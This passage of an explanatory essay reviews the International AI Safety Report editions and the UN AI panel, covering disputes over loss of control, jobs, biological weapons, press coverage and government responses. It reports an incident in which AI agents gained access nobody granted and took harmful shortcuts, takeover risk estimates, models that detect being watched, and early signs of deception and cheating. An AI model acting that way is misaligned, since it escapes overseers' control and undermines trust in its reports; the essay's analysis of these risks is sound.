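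The panel does not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents even today. This is more cautious than the 2026 report's statement, seven months earlier, that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

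The panel and the 2026 report differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The 2026 report uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The incident doesn't seem to meet the stricter definition, since people did stop it. So someone could accept everything in the brief and still agree with the February report about the systems of that time.

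Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the AI system did what its developers built it to do. They write that harmful shortcuts are the logical result of giving an agent a fixed goal, taking away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few rules. They see this as a failure of security and corporate oversight, and they object to reading agents' written notes as evidence of human-like motives. They think companies' legal liability is already reason enough to act, without invoking disputed catastrophes.

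The two sides partly agree, since the panel itself describes overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson and the critics essentially blame the third condition, the environment. They disagree about whether better security would solve the problem. If it would, preventing loss of control is mostly a matter of making companies take ordinary precautions. The panel worries that more capable agents will understand the safeguards and plan around them. On liability, Tucker and colleagues quote the brief's reply that it is hard to establish what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

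### What some of the contributors think

Several contributors have made their own positions public. Paul Christiano was a senior adviser to the interim report, though not to the later editions. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would "call the shots" and nobody could stop them.

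Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development goes as fast as possible. In a podcast a week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These figures are roughly consistent, since a 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is steady. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

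Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a senior adviser in 2025 and 2026, hosted the lectures. He said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field (2026) reports his reasons in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton said that an intelligent system does not necessarily want what people want, and that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared human oversight of such an AI to a five-year-old supervising an adult. He also argued that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. The study of convincing but false summaries involves the same problem.

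Three other contributors disagree: the senior adviser Arvind Narayanan; Rishi Bommasani, a writer on all three editions; and Sayash Kapoor, a writer on the last two. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that organisations can control an AI system without getting its goals exactly right. They can restrict what it may do, monitor it and build in fail-safes, as they do with other technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, so dangerous tendencies should show up early.

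A system that can detect when it is being watched could pass every early trial, which is a problem for this last argument. The summer incident is also a problem for it, because the agents gained access that nobody had granted them. But the incident also shows how much depends on ordinary security, which is where Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this leads to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hinton's analogy starts from an AI far more intelligent than its overseers, so much of the disagreement is about whether people will ever be in that position.

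### Jobs

Economists disagree about whether AI will create enough new work to replace what it automates. In the interim report, many economists expected that new jobs and higher demand elsewhere would offset the losses, partly or completely. Their view has some historical support, since by 2018 over 60% of workers had job titles that were unknown in 1940. Others thought it plausible or even likely that AI would displace workers faster than new jobs appeared. Bengio described the most extreme scenarios, in which demand for labour falls dramatically, as "relatively fringe" among economists.

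That label did not last. In 2025, Bengio called similar claims controversial, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues simply reported them as one side of the disagreement. They trace the disagreement to two questions, whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. If AI can also do the new jobs, the historical comparison no longer holds. Economists who agree on how labour markets work can therefore make opposite predictions because they expect different things from AI.

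All three editions cite an estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The estimate covers jobs with tasks that AI could perform or help with, and is not a forecast of job losses. Some workers in those jobs may become more productive and earn more.

By 2026, studies in Denmark and the United States had found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that since late 2022 employment had fallen for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had held steady or grown for older workers in the same occupations. Both findings can be true, because a fall in junior hiring can be too small to show up in national totals. They do little to settle the larger disagreement, which is about AI systems far more capable than the ones studied.

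### Biological weapons

The interim report found no strong evidence that the AI systems of 2024 posed a present risk of helping people develop biological weapons. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead emphasized that several companies had released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

These two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. The interim report examined whether there was strong evidence of danger, while the companies examined whether they could show that their models were safe, and found that they could not. The companies failed to rule out a risk, which is different from finding one, so their decision does not prove that any novice has come closer to making a weapon.

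Bengio and colleagues also link the heightened concern to real advances in AI's scientific abilities. In his January 2025 note, Bengio had written that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence for biological risks. The companies chose to add safeguards before they had proof of harm, which is one way to respond to the evidence dilemma. An expert who considers the risk small could support that choice if the safeguards are cheap, but object if they hinder legitimate research.

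## How was the report received?

In May 2024, journalists treated the disagreement as the main news. A Canadian Press story, *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory 'remarkably uncertain'* (rdnewsnow, 2024), opens with experts who "can't agree on the risk the technology poses". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* and the Independent's *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says* (Landi, 2024) have the same emphasis.

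The Canadian Press headline makes a stronger claim than its story, which also reports that experts agreed existing systems posed no risk of loss of control. None of the three stories explains why experts expected different rates of progress. Bengio had hoped for more than this when he wrote, in the foreword the UK government published with the interim report, that "by dissecting these differences, we pave the way for informed policy-making".

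The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained the dispute in a longer summary and named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a leading advocate of the view that progress needs new breakthroughs. The firm described the dispute as "between the panel members", but the interim report attributes the opposing views only to "experts". Landi made a related mistake, writing that the government nominees had compiled the report. Together, these accounts suggest that the governments' representatives disagreed about the future of AI, which the interim report does not show.

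By 2025 the headlines had shifted to other subjects. The Guardian's headline on Bengio's first full report listed its subjects as "jobs, climate, cyberwar and more". A week later, Sky News led with a warning from Bengio, the report's chair and the "godfather" of AI, that an arms race could make "superhuman" systems more dangerous. Neither headline mentioned that experts disagree.

Coverage of the 2026 report was more mixed. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) stresses uncertainty throughout, including the four possible paths to 2030 and the dispute over jobs. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the day of publication, begins with risks "once considered fantastical" that are "quickly becoming reality". Bengio himself made the narrower claim that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the examples were early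 signs of deception, cheating and models recognising their situation. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, similarly told China Daily that the team now had far more empirical evidence to rely on. Stronger evidence that models can deceive people does not mean that experts now agree on where this will lead.

### What governments did with it

Before the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that Bengio's work would "play a substantial role informing our discussions". She was describing plans for the meeting, so her statement does not show that the report changed what any government did.

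At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to MeriTalk, a US government technology news site. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined, as eWeek reported. Britain had commissioned the International AI Safety Report and hosted its secretariat, so a government could reject the declaration and still support the report's science.

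At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio discussed the report with officials and two of the report's senior advisers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) has the transcript. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared her country's position to its role in aviation, where it builds no aircraft but runs a major airport and needs to know that the planes are safe. She wanted scientific findings to lead to standards and laws, but warned that badly targeted rules would give citizens a false sense of protection.

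Teo's example of such a law requires platforms to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. Singapore passed it in 2025, before the report she was discussing came out, so it isn't evidence of that report's influence. The Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities from a 2025 conference in Singapore, has a clearer connection because it builds explicitly on that year's International AI Safety Report. Teo said she hoped to update the priorities and expected systems of several interacting AI agents to feature prominently.

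Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, said he was watching cybersecurity risk most closely. He praised the report's account of how AI can help at many stages of a cyberattack. His institute was already studying what happens when AI systems combine those skills with greater autonomy. The institute also hosts the report's secretariat, so he is not a neutral judge.

### The United States withholds its support

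The United States did not back the 2026 report when it came out on 3 February. Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It had nominated members to the 2024 and 2025 panels, and the 2025 report had listed the Department of Commerce. The department did not respond to a request for comment on the decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations with a nominee on the panel, one fewer than before.

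The US may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements generally. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, it had also strongly opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Axios (2025) reported that policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke at a meeting on AI safety held alongside the General Assembly that month, but no US official did.

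Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the same position in Delhi two weeks after the report came out. He spoke about "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

A general retreat is therefore the more likely explanation, but it doesn't explain everything. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and binds nobody, so a government could oppose global governance and still support the report. The change of president probably matters too. The 2025 report came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, and its writers had finished in December, so American participation was largely the previous administration's decision.

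The practical effect on the science was small. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, remained a senior adviser, as did Russell and Narayanan, and American companies still reviewed the draft. The political loss is harder to measure, since most leading AI developers are American. Bengio thought wider agreement between countries was better.

Equitable Futures' newsletter post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* accused the US of refusing to back "the international scientific consensus documenting these risks". Bengio and colleagues did find a high degree of convergence on their core findings, but they also recorded open disputes about loss of control, jobs and the pace of progress. The refusal does not show which findings, if any, the US government rejects. Governments that back the report do not endorse particular sentences, and the 2026 edition has no annex where a nominee could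 have recorded an objection.

### Present harms and social effects

Some of the pressure to cover present harms came from inside the project. Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, contributed to the interim report's analysis of bias and of languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. Okolo (2024), in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, called for more governments, researchers and civil society groups from the Global South to take part in international work on AI. She pointed out that most language data used to train models is in English and reflects Western cultures, which makes the models worse at questions about other societies. Assessors may overlook such failures if few of them come from those societies.

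Computer Weekly noted that the 2026 report, which is narrower in scope, discusses discrimination only briefly. The 2025 report had called for a "holistic and participatory approach" to reducing bias, with a variety of perspectives and stakeholders. On this subject, the magazine found that the 2026 report mainly argues that open AI models let more of the world take part in development.

At the Delhi session, Nelson defended the report's breadth. She said she had stayed involved because it looks beyond catastrophic risks to job losses, manipulation and the loss of human autonomy. In her view, these harms are most dangerous in combination, because a society facing them all may lose its cohesion and weaken its democracy. She argued that a medical AI that misdiagnoses patients is in some ways as important to think about as a biological threat. Bengio agreed and added that because so many people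 use these systems, their social effects could also become catastrophic, though perhaps more slowly.

Nelson's defence works well for jobs and autonomy, which have their own sections in the 2026 report, but less well for bias, because coverage of it did shrink.

Teo made a more practical case for starting with what she called "near and present dangers". She said policymakers across Southeast Asia were under pressure from voters over offensive AI-generated images. If discussions of AI safety seem too theoretical, those officials may lose interest before their countries have learned to cooperate. Her argument is about keeping politicians' attention, so someone who worries mainly about loss of control could accept it.

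### Bengio as chair and campaigner

Bengio cannot recommend policies in the report, but he does so elsewhere. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, he called the dangers of AI "real and imminent" and accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate". He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy.

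He also acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated", but his tone in the speech is much more alarmed than that of the report he chairs, which includes the views of experts who consider loss of control implausible. His two roles could conflict. A chair who has strong views and makes the final decision on content could bias a review without writing anything false, for example by choosing which evidence comes first.

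The disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views offers little protection against this, because it is only guidance on how to interpret the text. The choice of contributors offers more, since Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani all worked on the 2026 edition and trust ordinary safeguards much more than Bengio does. Bengio also tries to keep his roles separate in public. Transformer notes that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair, when he predicted that rival countries would come to see an international agreement as in their own interest.

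In Delhi, he said that everyone has biases, including him, so science needs a group of people who can catch each other's unsupported claims. He added that scientists should put in writing only what they are "totally sure about", especially when policymakers will rely on it.

This standard helps explain why the report so often refers to "some experts". Nobody knows whether people will lose control of future AI systems, but the writers can be sure that some experts expect it and others don't, so they can include the forecast as a report of opinion.

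Outsiders can't easily tell how well the group restrains its chair, Bengio, because he has the last word and nobody has to publish the reviewers' comments. The 2026 edition explains why sceptics doubt loss of control better than earlier editions did, which is indirect evidence that he isn't using the text to campaign. The narrower scope could reflect his priorities, since it brings the report closer to the risks he speaks about most, but it could also be because the UN was setting up a body to cover the rest.

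### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created that body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

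| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Independent researchers under the chair; government nominees comment | The 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity |
| Subject | General-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them | Opportunities as well as risks, including health, education, agriculture and human rights, but no military uses |
| Who decides the content | The chair | The panel |
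| What contributors agree to | Nobody has to agree with any given sentence | Members affirm "broad" agreement but need not endorse every point |

The two reports differ in subject matter on purpose. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* acknowledges AI's "immense potential benefits" but describes the report as focusing on risks and how to reduce them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) aims for a "balanced" assessment and includes cases such as an AI system that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

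The panel wanted a balanced report, but some headlines were still alarming. According to Shein, the panel's "startling conclusion" is that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That sentence closely follows a comment by Bengio in the press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes. The executive summary says more cautiously that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* is closer to the balance the panel wanted.

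The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, and it does this best on the economy. The forecasts it collects range from AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. This finding qualifies the 2026 International AI Safety Report's explanation that the dispute over jobs comes partly from different expectations about what AI will be able to do.

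The panel is less convincing on employment studies. Employment fell among young American workers, while effects in Denmark were near zero, and the panel takes this difference as evidence that institutions affect the outcome. That may well be true, but the American finding covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the two results need not conflict.

The panel records less disagreement about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report does. In its section on AI agents, the panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. The section does not mention the experts who consider loss of control implausible. The panel's examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" include jobs and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

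The two reports also may not be independent confirmation of each other. They share a chair, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for several claims, including the evidence dilemma.

### Whether both reports will continue

Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed keeping two separate processes. The UN would cover a broad range of AI issues over several years, while independent scientists outside it would keep producing an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie worried that a purely scientific process under the UN could dilute the content on risk. The preliminary report's firm language on loss of control suggests this has not happened so far. Carnegie's other argument, that a separate group can work faster and in more technical depth, still applies.

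The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more secure future than the International AI Safety Report. The panel's mandate requires an annual report, and the next is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. It also plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. In Delhi, Bengio said he was committed to "continue supporting such reporting", but this was a personal promise, not a commission for a third edition of the International AI Safety Report.

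He also suggested that scientists, economists and social scientists could set out several reasonable policies, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without recommending one. Neither body yet provides such an analysis.
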